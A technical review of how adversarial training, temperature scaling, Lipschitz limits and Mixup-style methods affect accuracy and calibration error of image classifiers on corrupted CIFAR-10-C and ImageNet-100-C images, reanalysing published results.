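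If an experimenter fits the temperature T on clean data, the adversarially trained classifier returns to a slope of 2 and becomes identical to the standard one. Both then have an ECE of 9.9% at variance 2, and their ECEs match in every other row. The adversarially trained classifier's advantage under noise came entirely from its lower slope, and dividing the standard classifier's log-odds by 2 would have given the same advantage.

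### What one feature leaves out

Accuracy is the same for both classifiers in every row, so this model cannot show adversarial training improving what a network recognises. A model with two features can, if the second feature is independent of the first and also has variance 1, but has means of only ±0.4, and the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.5. The standard classifier then has slopes of 2 and 0.8, and the adversarially trained classifier has slopes of 1 and 0. The second slope is 0 because the attacker can more than reverse the difference between that feature's means, so any weight on it would raise the loss.

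Ignoring the weak feature slightly lowers the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on clean data, to 84.1% from the standard classifier's 85.9%. If a corruption raises the variance of the weak feature from 1 to 10 and leaves the strong one unchanged, the standard classifier's accuracy falls to 76.4%, and it becomes overconfident, with an ECE of 11.1%. The adversarially trained classifier keeps its accuracy of 84.1% and its clean-data ECE of 10.6%, which comes from underconfidence. The two ECEs are nearly equal, but fitting T on clean data reduces the adversarially trained classifier's ECE to 0 on both clean and corrupted data. The standard classifier's ECE on corrupted data stays at 11.1% because it was already calibrated on clean data.

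Temperature scaling thus removes the advantage in the one-feature case and reveals it in the two-feature case. Comparing real networks after fitting a temperature on clean images is a good way to find out which case they resemble more.

Theorists have studied more general versions of this set-up. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that the classifier with the fewest errors under attack is still linear with any number of features, any covariance between them and unequal class frequencies. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that ℓ2 adversarial training can raise accuracy on clean data when no linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly.

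The illustration also assumes unlimited training data, so the standard classifier starts out perfectly calibrated. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) simulated logistic regression, the same kind of classifier, with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 training examples. The classifier was overconfident at every sample size, even though the data came from a logistic model. A real standard classifier therefore usually starts with too steep a slope, which adversarial training may correct, overcorrect or undercorrect.

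In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks and found it overconfident on clean images, with an ECE of 7.7% against 4.7% for a standard ResNet-18. The signed calibration errors imply that adversarial training lowered mean confidence by about three points, from 98% to 95%. Accuracy fell by six points, from 93% to 87%. The drop in confidence matches the one-feature model, but in that model accuracy cannot fall more than confidence.

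### Output scales fixed by design

The hypersphere embedding in the leaderboard network with an ECE of 70% comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*. It makes each logit the cosine of the angle between the image's feature vector and a class's weight vector, so every logit lies between −1 and 1. With ten classes, confidence is highest when one logit is 1 and the other nine are −1:

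e / (e + 9/e) ≈ 0.45

The network's accuracy is 85.14%, so the limit on its confidence forces an ECE of at least 40%. In practice that limit is lower. If the ten class vectors are spread as evenly as possible, an image that lies exactly on one of them has a cosine of −1/9 with each of the others and a confidence of 25%.

During training, Pang and colleagues multiply the cosines by 15 before the softmax, but their formula for the network's output omits this factor. If an image's top cosine is 0.46 above the nine others, its confidence is 99% with the factor and 15% without it. The 70% ECE implies a mean confidence of about 15%, so the missing factor is enough to explain this extreme ECE. A temperature of 1/15 would restore the factor.

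In the simplest comparison, a network trained with PGD attacks averaged 77.23% accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C without the embedding and 77.29% with it. Such a design choice can therefore move ECE by tens of points while barely changing accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues also found that activation functions and pooling strongly influence confidence. Comparisons between published networks with different components mix these effects with the effect of adversarial training.

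### Smoother functions

In the one-feature model, the slope measures how much the output can change when the input moves a little. The corresponding number for a network is its Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number such that the distance between two images' logits is never more than L times the distance between the images. To resist small attacks, a network needs logits that change slowly relative to the margin between classes. Such logits also tend to stay close to one another, which lowers confidence.

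The networks on the leaderboard fit this account. Croce and colleagues estimated each network's smoothness near test images by searching within 8/255 of each image for the two points whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between them. Among the WideResNet-28-10 networks, the one with standard training was the least smooth at every layer.

Chiron and colleagues tested the connection directly by building networks with a fixed upper limit on L and training one for each of several limits. Their CIFAR-10 results on clean images were:

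| Limit on L | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 23.0%, underconfident | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 13.5%, underconfident | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 3.2%, underconfident | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 1.6%, overconfident | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 5.5%, overconfident | 32.8% |

A tight limit on how quickly a network's output can change prevents it from moving abruptly from near-certainty about one class to near-certainty about another, so it has to spread its probabilities even where the true answer is clear. As the limit loosens, confidence rises relative to accuracy, just as it does with a steeper slope.

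Temperature scaling a trained network is not equivalent to training it with a different limit on L, even though dividing the logits by T also divides L by T. The network trained with a limit of 1 was best calibrated when its logits were multiplied by about 1.85, while the best limit to train with was about 32. The limit changes what the network learns, and at 1 it learned too little to be accurate. Temperature scaling doesn't change the learned features. It also doesn't change robustness, because the guaranteed safe distance around an image is the margin between the top two logits divided by √2·L, and temperature scaling divides both the margin and L by T.

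After each pass through the training data, Lipschitz scaling training (LiST) fits a temperature T on a held-out tenth of the images and divides the network's Lipschitz limit by T. This tightens the limit when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting limits from 0.01 to 10 all ended within 3% of one another, near 35. The resulting network had an ECE of 0.79% without temperature scaling afterwards, an accuracy of 86.6% and an accuracy under attack of 43.3%.

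A second version adds a margin to the training loss, so the correct logit must exceed the others by more. It had an ECE of 1.17%, an accuracy of 76.9% and an accuracy under attack of 53.0%. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 was more accurate under attack, at 61.9%, but its ECE was 7.7%. So a model can be both robust and well calibrated on clean images, with some loss of accuracy. These ECEs are weak evidence of calibration on corrupted images, because the method sets the limit using clean ones.

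### Easily attacked images

After standard training, the one-feature classifier has the right confidence at every distance from the boundary, but real networks do not. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how small a change, in ℓ2 length, could alter a standard network's prediction on each clean test image. They sorted the images by this distance into ten equal groups and calculated each group's accuracy, confidence and ECE. They did this for a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

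Accuracy and confidence both rose with the distance, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. ECE was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack and generally much higher for those that were easier to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked images were fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set reduced overfitting.

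If a standard network's overconfidence is concentrated near its decision boundaries, adversarial training lowers confidence roughly where it is too high. In the one-feature model, reducing the slope from 2 to 1 lowers confidence by 15 points at a distance of 1 from the boundary but by less than 5 points at a distance of 3. This explanation is only an inference from the two results, since Qin and colleagues did not measure how adversarial training changes confidence in each group.

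One study tested whether lowering confidence for easily attacked images improves calibration, without training on attacked images. The method builds on label smoothing, which replaces the training label with a mixture of the label and equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class. The method divides the training images into ten groups by how easily an attack succeeds and gives each group its own smoothing weight. After every pass through the data, it compares confidence with accuracy in the corresponding group of held-out images and lowers the target for the correct class if confidence is too high.

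The table gives the mean ECE on corrupted images, over 19 corruption types for CIFAR-10-C and 15 for ImageNet-C:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Label smoothing, one weight | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| One weight, adjusted during training | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Ten weights, by ease of attack | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Average of five networks, ordinary labels | 6.5% | 4.2% |

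The third and fourth rows differ only in the grouping, which cut ECE by a third on CIFAR-10-C and by about a seventh on ImageNet-C. This supports the idea that where the overconfidence occurs matters as well as its average size. On ImageNet-C, however, averaging five ordinary networks did considerably better.

The lower ECE didn't come from better recognition. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a more compute-intensive variant that recomputed the attacks during training reduced ECE from 18.2% to 13.2%, while accuracy only moved from 52.0% to 52.1%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, reached an ECE of 14.0%. A low ECE in an adversarially trained network is therefore not evidence that it recognises corrupted images better.

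### Training against underconfidence

An attack can also target a classifier's confidence. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) show that small perturbations can seriously damage calibration, and they derive limits on the damage. They report that training on attacks designed to harm calibration can improve it.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, aim specifically at underconfidence. Their inverse attack looks for a small change that keeps the prediction correct but makes confidence as low as possible. It minimises the sum of two losses, one for the correct label and one, with weight λ, for equal probabilities over all K classes. At the minimum, the correct class has a probability of

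(1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

With ten classes and λ = 5, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.25 and each other class about 0.083, so its prediction is still correct but has low confidence.

Inverse adversarial training uses these images with their correct labels. In the one-feature model, this would raise the slope, whereas ordinary adversarial training lowers it. The attack brings correctly classified inputs close to the boundary without crossing it and moves misclassified ones towards the correct side, so training inputs near the boundary are more often on the correct side. Combining the two methods could offset the loss of confidence that ordinary adversarial training causes.

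Cheng and colleagues tried the combination with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network resisted PGD attacks as well as one given ordinary adversarial training, and was better calibrated under inverse attacks. The evidence is thin, however, because the paper is an unfinished draft in which the two tables meant to compare training methods are empty and the main results appear only as curves. The effect of the inverse attacks also depended heavily on whether they were tested on the network they were made for. At a radius of 0.03 they made a ResNet-18 underconfident by 69 points, but attacks made for one network and tested on another left confidence between 2 and 7 points too high.

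Random noise had the opposite effect to the inverse attack. As the noise size grew from 0.02 to 0.1, a network with ordinary training became more overconfident. The standard classifier in the one-feature model also becomes more overconfident when the variance rises.

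## Does adversarial training lower calibration error on corrupted images?

Adversarial training lowers calibration error on CIFAR-10-C, at least for the networks that Kireev and colleagues trained. Their standard network had an ECE of 16.6% on the corrupted images, and their two adversarially trained networks had 10.8% and 10.5%. On ImageNet-100-C, training against ℓ2 attacks lowered ECE slightly, and training against ℓ∞ attacks raised it.

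They used only PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, and trained it for 150 passes through CIFAR-10 or 100 through ImageNet-100. In adversarial training, they attacked every image, mostly with one-step attacks. Their only other alterations were random flips and crops, because richer alterations can resemble the test corruptions.

On CIFAR-10 they tried seven ℓ∞ radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and eight ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 1. On ImageNet-100 they tried eight ℓ∞ radii from 0.01/255 to 4/255 and four ℓ2 radii from 0.02 to 0.2. For each norm they then reported the network with the highest accuracy on the corrupted test images. The table gives their results before temperature scaling, averaged over the 15 corruption types and five severities:

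| Test set | Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ℓ∞ attacks, ε = 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ℓ2 attacks, ε = 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-100-C | Standard | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100-C | ℓ∞ attacks | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100-C | ℓ2 attacks | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

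Both kinds of adversarial training substantially improved accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-100-C, the ℓ∞ network gained 0.2 points of accuracy, but its ECE worsened by 2.4 points. The ℓ2 network's ECE improved by only 0.6 points. The caption to these results, in which Kireev and colleagues write that both kinds of training substantially improve accuracy and ECE on corrupted images, is therefore accurate for CIFAR-10-C but not for ImageNet-100-C.

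### More accuracy or less confidence?

ECE can fall because a network becomes more accurate or because it becomes less confident. Kireev and colleagues did not publish mean confidences, but their numbers constrain them. ECE is the sum of its overconfident part O and its underconfident part U, and mean confidence minus accuracy is O − U, so

mean confidence = accuracy + ECE − 2U

If a network is overconfident in every bin, U is zero and its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE. On CIFAR-10-C, this gives a mean confidence of 91.2% for the standard network, 93.5% for the ℓ∞ network and 93.9% for the ℓ2 network, so the adversarially trained networks were probably more confident on corrupted images than the standard one. Compared with the standard network, the ℓ∞ network gained 8.1 points of accuracy and an estimated 2.3 points of confidence. The difference between these gains equals its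 5.8-point reduction in ECE.

This is an inference that depends on the networks being overconfident nearly everywhere, which has decent support. Kireev and colleagues found that the best temperature on clean images was above 1 for every CIFAR-10 network they compared, and corruption usually makes overconfidence worse, as Hekler and colleagues found for older architectures. The inference can also hold if some bins are underconfident. For the ℓ∞ network to have had lower mean confidence than the standard one, its U would have to be at least 1.15 points larger than the standard network's, out of a total ECE of 10.8 points.

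A second calculation needs no assumption about the direction of the errors. Kireev and colleagues also measured ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images, so one can compare how much accuracy each network lost to corruption with how much its ECE rose. The last row is their own method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which perturbs the activations of several layers as well as the pixels:

| Training | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE | Accuracy lost to corruption | Rise in ECE per point of accuracy lost |
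|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9% | 16.6% | 20.5 points | 0.67 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 3.9% | 10.8% | 10.6 points | 0.65 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 3.7% | 10.5% | 10.2 points | 0.67 |
| RLAT | 4.0% | 9.9% | 9.0 points | 0.66 |

The last column is nearly constant across the four networks, with each point of accuracy lost to corruption adding about two-thirds of a point to ECE. Adversarial training roughly halved both the loss of accuracy and the rise in ECE. At its own rate, a standard network that lost only 10.6 points of accuracy would have reached an ECE of about 10.0%, slightly better than the ℓ∞ network's 10.8%. Four networks of one architecture are too few to establish a general rule, but they give no sign that adversarial training at these radii improved calibration separately from accuracy.

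### Other ways to gain accuracy

If the drop in ECE comes from higher accuracy, other methods that raise accuracy on corrupted images should lower ECE too. Kireev and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10-C. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images. DeepAugment adds training images distorted by another neural network, and AugMix combines several randomly altered copies of each image. AugMix can also use a Jensen-Shannon (JSD) loss term, which penalises differences between the network's predictions for those copies. The last column gives accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest mean confidence each network could have had.

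| Training | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 16.6% | 91.2% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% | 13.2% | 93.7% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 82.7% | 10.8% | 93.5% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 83.4% | 10.5% | 93.9% |
| RLAT | 84.1% | 9.9% | 94.0% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 9.1% | 94.1% |
| DeepAugment | 85.3% | 8.7% | 94.0% |
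| AugMix | 86.6% | 6.9% | 93.5% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| AugMix with the JSD term | 88.6% | 6.5% | 95.1% |

Accuracy varies by 14 points across these networks, while the last column varies by less than 4. For most of the networks, ECE is close to 94% minus accuracy, whatever the training method. However, AugMix with RLAT and AugMix with the JSD term have almost the same accuracy but ECEs that differ by 2 points, so confidence does vary somewhat between methods.

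The two Gaussian rows also show why small worst-case perturbations can work better than much larger random ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise of a given standard deviation nearly always has about the same length, so a network trained only on noisy images gets examples from a thin shell around each image and none from inside it. Kireev and colleagues measured the average loss on 1,000 test images as they varied the noise. The network trained on noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 had its lowest loss near that level and higher loss at both weaker and stronger noise, which they call σ-overfitting. Leaving half the training images clean removed most of this effect and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions, so both networks had an unfair advantage on that measure. Adversarial training searches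 the whole ball around each image, and its loss had no such dip at a particular noise level.

### What a larger radius changes

Kireev and colleagues blame the radius for the earlier poor results on corruptions, because researchers had mostly tested published networks trained at standard radii. With ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% at 1/255 but only 73.8% at 8/255, slightly below the standard network. Accuracy followed the same curve with ℓ2 attacks:

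| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

They explain the decline by the accuracy that a network loses on clean images as the radius grows, which eventually outweighs the extra robustness.

ECE, by contrast, tended to decrease over the whole range of radii for both norms. Kireev and colleagues say this is expected because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. At large radii, then, the improvement in ECE cannot come from accuracy. If the ℓ∞ network at 8/255 had an ECE no higher than the 10.8% at 1/255, its accuracy of 73.8% would mean that its mean confidence was at most 84.6%, well below the 91.2% inferred for the standard network at nearly the same accuracy.

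ECE falls as the training radius grows, but for different reasons at small and large radii. Near 1/255, the network classifies more corrupted images correctly than a standard network and is about as confident. Near 8/255, it is no more accurate on them than a standard network but much less confident. Either network could have an ECE of 10%, so choosing a radius by ECE alone would mean passing over the most accurate network for one trained at a larger radius.

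### Which corruptions improve

The CIFAR-10-C average also hides large differences between corruptions. Averaging the accuracies that Kireev and colleagues give for each corruption produces the following for the four groups:

| Corruption group | Standard | ℓ2 attacks, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Blur | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Weather | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Digital | 79.2% | 82.6% |

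Three of the 15 corruptions, all types of noise, account for about two-thirds of the average gain. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 47.1% to 83.4%. Kireev and colleagues state that ℓ2 adversarial training helps in every corruption group, but in their per-corruption figures, results for the weather group got slightly worse.

The weather result comes from fog, where accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Accuracy on contrast, in the digital group, fell from 76.4% to 63.5%. Accuracy on both was lower even at the smallest ℓ2 radius, 0.01, and at a radius of 1 it was down to 54.1% on fog and 44.0% on contrast. The best radius also differed between the corruptions that improved, at 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

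Kireev and colleagues did not report ECE for each corruption, and adversarial training may well have worsened it under fog and contrast. If the rate of two-thirds of a point of ECE per point of lost accuracy held for fog alone, the standard network's ECE there would be about 7% and the ℓ2 network's about 14%. These estimates extrapolate from averages and could be far off, but the average improvement may not apply to a camera whose images are mostly degraded by fog.

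The accuracy gain also depends on severity. On CIFAR-10-C, the ℓ2 network was more accurate than the standard one by 3.5 points at the mildest severity and 13.9 points at the worst.

### ImageNet-100-C

On ImageNet-100-C, adversarial training improved accuracy very little. The ℓ∞ network was slightly less accurate than the standard one at severities 1 to 3 and slightly more accurate at 4 and 5, scoring 27.4% against 25.4% at severity 5. The ℓ2 network was also less accurate than the standard one at severities 1 and 2.

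If these networks were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence on corrupted images was 57.5% for the standard network, 60.1% for the ℓ∞ network and 57.8% for the ℓ2 network. The ℓ∞ network would then be 2.6 points more confident than the standard network, with almost no gain in accuracy to justify it. The assumption is less secure here than on CIFAR-10, the only dataset for which Kireev and colleagues explicitly say the networks were overconfident.

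By contrast, a network in the same comparison trained with Fast PAT was better calibrated than the standard network but less accurate. Fast PAT is a form of adversarial training that limits attacks by a learned measure of visual similarity. For ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues used a larger network, a ResNet-50 that the method's inventors had already trained. Its ECE was 8.0%, against 10.0% for the standard network, but its accuracy was lower on both clean images (71.5% against 86.6%) and corrupted ones (45.2% against 47.5%). Its mean confidence on corrupted images was at most 53.2%. It also had a lower ECE than both networks trained on ℓp attacks, and it was the least accurate of these four networks.

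### How far the result can be trusted

Every ECE in the experiment comes from an 18-layer network, apart from that ResNet-50. Kireev and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a WideResNet-28-10 but reported only its accuracy. On corrupted images, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.8% with ℓ∞ attacks and 85.5% with ℓ2 attacks, slightly larger gains than the ResNet-18's. If ECE follows accuracy, it should have improved by a similar amount.

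They also chose each radius by accuracy on the same corrupted images they used to report results. This matters little for CIFAR-10-C, since accuracy stays between 82.9% and 83.4% for ℓ2 radii from 0.08 to 0.2. As a check, they chose the radii again using the four extra corruptions that most papers leave out. Only the radius for the ℓ∞ network on ImageNet-100 changed. Its accuracy on the main corruptions stayed at 47.7%, but they did not report how its ECE changed, which would be useful to know because this is the only network whose calibration got worse.

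Random variation between training runs is also a problem. Kireev and colleagues trained RLAT three times on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points in corrupted accuracy, but they did not report one for ECE. Accuracy can be stable across runs while ECE is not, as happened in a more recent experiment.

### Mixup and distributionally robust training

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is about networks trained on blended images. Mixup replaces each training image with a weighted average of two images and averages their labels with the same weights. NoisyMix blends the images' representations inside the network and adds noise. Both make networks more accurate on corrupted images, but strong blending can leave them badly calibrated.

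To repair this, Hu and colleagues borrowed from distributionally robust optimisation, a relative of adversarial training. It minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions that lie within a distance ρ of the training data. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. In the version that caps how far any single image may move, the objective is the same as that of adversarial training. The general problem is hard to solve, so they used an approximation:

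average loss + ρ · (average of ‖gradient of the loss‖^q)^(1/q)

The gradient penalty uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. At small radii, adversarial training approximates a similar penalty, because the worst change of length ε raises the loss by about ε times the size of this gradient. The gradient penalty therefore penalises roughly what a small attack would exploit, without computing any attacks. However, Kireev and colleagues reached 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with a gradient penalty alone, against 83.4% with ℓ2 adversarial training.

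The table gives results on CIFAR-10-C for a PreAct ResNet-18, with ECE over ten bins rather than 15:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.45% | 17.56% |
| Mixup | 79.25% | 12.44% |
| Mixup with gradient penalty | 80.75% | 7.25% |
| NoisyMix | 91.47% | 20.76% |
| NoisyMix with gradient penalty | 91.72% | 7.77% |
| NoisyMix, weaker blending | 91.49% | 4.17% |
| NoisyMix, weaker blending, with gradient penalty | 91.25% | 2.65% |

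The standard network's accuracy and ECE are close to the 74.6% and 16.6% that Kireev and colleagues found. Adding the penalty lowers NoisyMix's ECE by 13 points and barely changes its accuracy. The penalty lowers ECE for all three blending methods on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and does so again with a WideResNet-28×2.

This appears to be the pure gain in calibration that was missing from the adversarial training results, but it comes from reducing underconfidence rather than overconfidence. NoisyMix misclassifies only 8.5% of the corrupted images, so overconfidence can account for at most 8.5 points of its 20.76% ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, as expected from training on averaged labels. If the network was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 71%, and the penalty raised it to about 84%.

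The penalty seems to raise calibration error when a network is not underconfident. When Hu and colleagues added it to Mixup with weak blending, ECE rose from 10.14% to 10.98% on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.46% to 10.69% on CIFAR-100-C. Those networks were probably overconfident on corrupted images, and raising their confidence would make that worse. The penalty may therefore not help a standard network, which is also overconfident under corruption, but Hu and colleagues did not report results for that combination.

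Weaker blending is also a simpler remedy. On CIFAR-10-C, it cut NoisyMix's ECE to 4.17% without reducing accuracy, a bigger improvement than the penalty made with strong blending. On CIFAR-100-C, it cut ECE from 21.67% to 4.07% but reduced accuracy by 2.2 points.

It is also odd that the size of the penalty made almost no difference. When Hu and colleagues raised ρ fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005, the ECE of NoisyMix on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 6.97% and 7.90%. As ρ approaches zero, ECE should return towards 20.76%, so either the penalty reaches its full effect below ρ = 0.0001 or something else differed between the training runs with and without it.

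Two of their tables report the same NoisyMix configuration (ρ = 0.0001, the same blending strength and the same random seed) from separate sets of runs, one of them on different hardware. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 91.80% in one and 91.59% in the other, but ECE was 7.60% and 10.72%. If ECE can differ by 3 points between two runs of the same recipe, the changes on ImageNet-100-C, 2.4 points worse for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.6 points better for ℓ2 attacks, could both be chance. The improvement of about 6 points on CIFAR-10-C is less likely to be chance, particularly because it appeared with both norms and with RLAT.

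### Recent benchmarks without ECE on corrupted images

Larger and newer comparisons have mostly not measured calibration on corrupted images. Hesse and colleagues tested their 326 networks on ImageNet-C only for accuracy, and measured calibration only on clean images.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared seven kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, all at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, with three random seeds each. Ordinary PGD training of a WideResNet-34-10 gave 76.1% accuracy on corrupted images, slightly above the 73.8% that Kireev and colleagues got at that radius with a smaller network. The best of the seven methods, their own, reached 79.9% with the same basic flips and crops. Their uncertainty scores measure how well a network's uncertainty identifies wrong predictions that a user could then reject. They do not list ECE among their metrics.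 The benchmark also has no standard network for comparison and no radius near 1/255, where Kireev and colleagues found the highest accuracy.

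## What changes when the temperature is refitted on clean images?

A classifier's confidence is easy to rescale before use, so a lower raw ECE matters little if temperature scaling brings the standard network down to the same level. Kireev and colleagues checked this by fitting a temperature to each network on clean images and then measuring ECE on the corrupted ones again. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE fell for every network, and the adversarially trained ones kept most of their lead. Results on ImageNet-100-C were mixed, with ECE rising for four networks.

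### How Kireev and colleagues fitted the temperature

Kireev and colleagues minimised ECE itself instead of the usual log loss, in four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the clean test images to get its logits.
2. For each t from 0.001 to 1, in steps of 0.001, compute the ECE with temperature t and again with temperature 1/t. This covers 1,999 temperatures between 0.001 and 1,000.
3. Keep the temperature with the lowest ECE, after checking that it does not lie at the edge of the grid.
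4. Divide the network's logits on the corrupted images by that same temperature and compute ECE there.

Grid search is better than gradient descent for finding the temperature that minimizes ECE, because ECE jumps whenever a prediction moves from one bin to the next, which makes its gradient a poor guide to the minimum. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used gradient descent in 2017, but with log loss.

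Fitting the temperature with log loss rather than ECE seems to change the resulting ECE by about one percentage point. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) fitted single temperatures on ImageNet with several objectives. For a ResNet-50, log loss gave an ECE of 2.04% and a smoothed version of ECE gave 3.16%. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, smoothed ECE did better, with 3.10% against 3.73% for log loss.

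Kireev and colleagues fitted the temperature T on clean images only, which imitates a user who can't know in advance how the images will be corrupted. The fit is not fully independent of the test, though, because CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of the same 10,000 test images whose labels were used to fit T. The effect is probably tiny, since fitting one number to 10,000 images leaves little room for overfitting, and every network gets the same small advantage.

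### What the refit does on CIFAR-10-C

| Training | ECE before | ECE after | Lead over standard, before | Lead over standard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.6% | 11.3% | | |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 10.8% | 6.7% | 5.8 points | 4.6 points |
| ℓ2 attacks | 10.5% | 5.8% | 6.1 points | 5.5 points |
| RLAT | 9.9% | 5.1% | 6.7 points | 6.2 points |

(One of the paper's own tables has 6.5% for the rescaled ℓ∞ network, where the text has 6.7%. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

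The best temperature was above 1 for every CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, mostly between 1.2 and 1.5, so the refit lowered every confidence. If a network assigns 99% to one class and the remaining 1% to a single other class, the 99% drops to 98% at T = 1.2 and to 96% at T = 1.5.

The refit slightly reduced the adversarially trained networks' lead in ECE points but increased it as a proportion of the standard network's ECE. The ℓ2 network's ECE went from 37% below the standard network's to 49% below. In the one-feature illustration, the same refit erased the lead because the two classifiers differed only in how steeply their confidence rose. The real networks' lead survives, so it must come mostly from something that a single temperature can't provide. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, because temperature scaling doesn't change any predicted class, and the ℓ∞ network classifies 8.1 points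 more of the corrupted images correctly than the standard network does.

The rescaled ECE seems to increase with the accuracy that a network loses between clean and corrupted images. The standard network lost 20.5 points of accuracy and ended with an ECE of 11.3%, or 0.55 points of ECE per point of accuracy lost. The ratio was 0.63 for the ℓ∞ network and 0.57 for both the ℓ2 network and RLAT. By this measure, adversarial training did not make confidence match accuracy any better as accuracy fell, but it cut the accuracy loss by about half.

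This would also explain why Kireev and colleagues found that the rescaled ECE tends to fall over the whole range of ℓ∞ radii, including the large radii where accuracy on corrupted images declines. Refitting brings mean confidence on clean images close to clean accuracy, which falls as the radius grows. Suppose two networks both label 74% of the corrupted images correctly, but one gets 95% of the clean images right and the other 83%. For the networks to stay calibrated under corruption, mean confidence must fall by 21 points in the first and only 9 in the second. The second will probably have the lower rescaled ECE, although it is no more accurate on corrupted images and much less accurate on clean ones.

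Rescaled ECE also depends on something other than lost accuracy. AugMix combined with RLAT lost 6.3 points of accuracy to corruption and had a rescaled ECE of 1.3%, the lowest in the CIFAR-10-C comparison. AugMix with the JSD term lost 6.4 points, but its rescaled ECE was 4.2%. Neither accuracy nor accuracy loss explains the size of this gap.

### Why the clean temperature is usually too low

After the refit, the standard network's ECE on CIFAR-10-C is still 11.3%, several times the usual ECE on clean images after temperature scaling. Most of this error is probably overconfidence, which a higher T would reduce.

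Rough arithmetic supports this. After the refit, a network's mean confidence on clean images is close to its clean accuracy, which is 95.1% for the standard network. On corrupted images, the standard network's accuracy is 74.6% and its mean confidence is at most 74.6 + 11.3 = 85.9%. Its mean confidence equals 85.9% if it is still overconfident at every confidence level. In that case, confidence fell by about 9 points while accuracy fell by 20.5. The same calculation for the ℓ2 network gives a fall of about 4 points in confidence and 10 in accuracy. For both networks, confidence fell less than half as much as accuracy.

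The one-feature classifier illustrates one reason for the lag. Noise pushes some inputs further from the decision boundary, often on the wrong side, and the classifier's confidence depends only on distance from that boundary. Doubling the feature's variance doubles the standard classifier's best temperature, from 1 to 2. Loss of contrast is one exception in the same model. Real networks mostly behave as this classifier does under noise. Hekler and colleagues found that corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six of their architectures.

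Kireev and colleagues didn't report which temperature would have been best for the corrupted images. A useful substitute comes from Guo, Tao and colleagues, who tested temperature scaling on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over the corruption types. The accuracies show how hard these images are:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE, no scaling | ECE, one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
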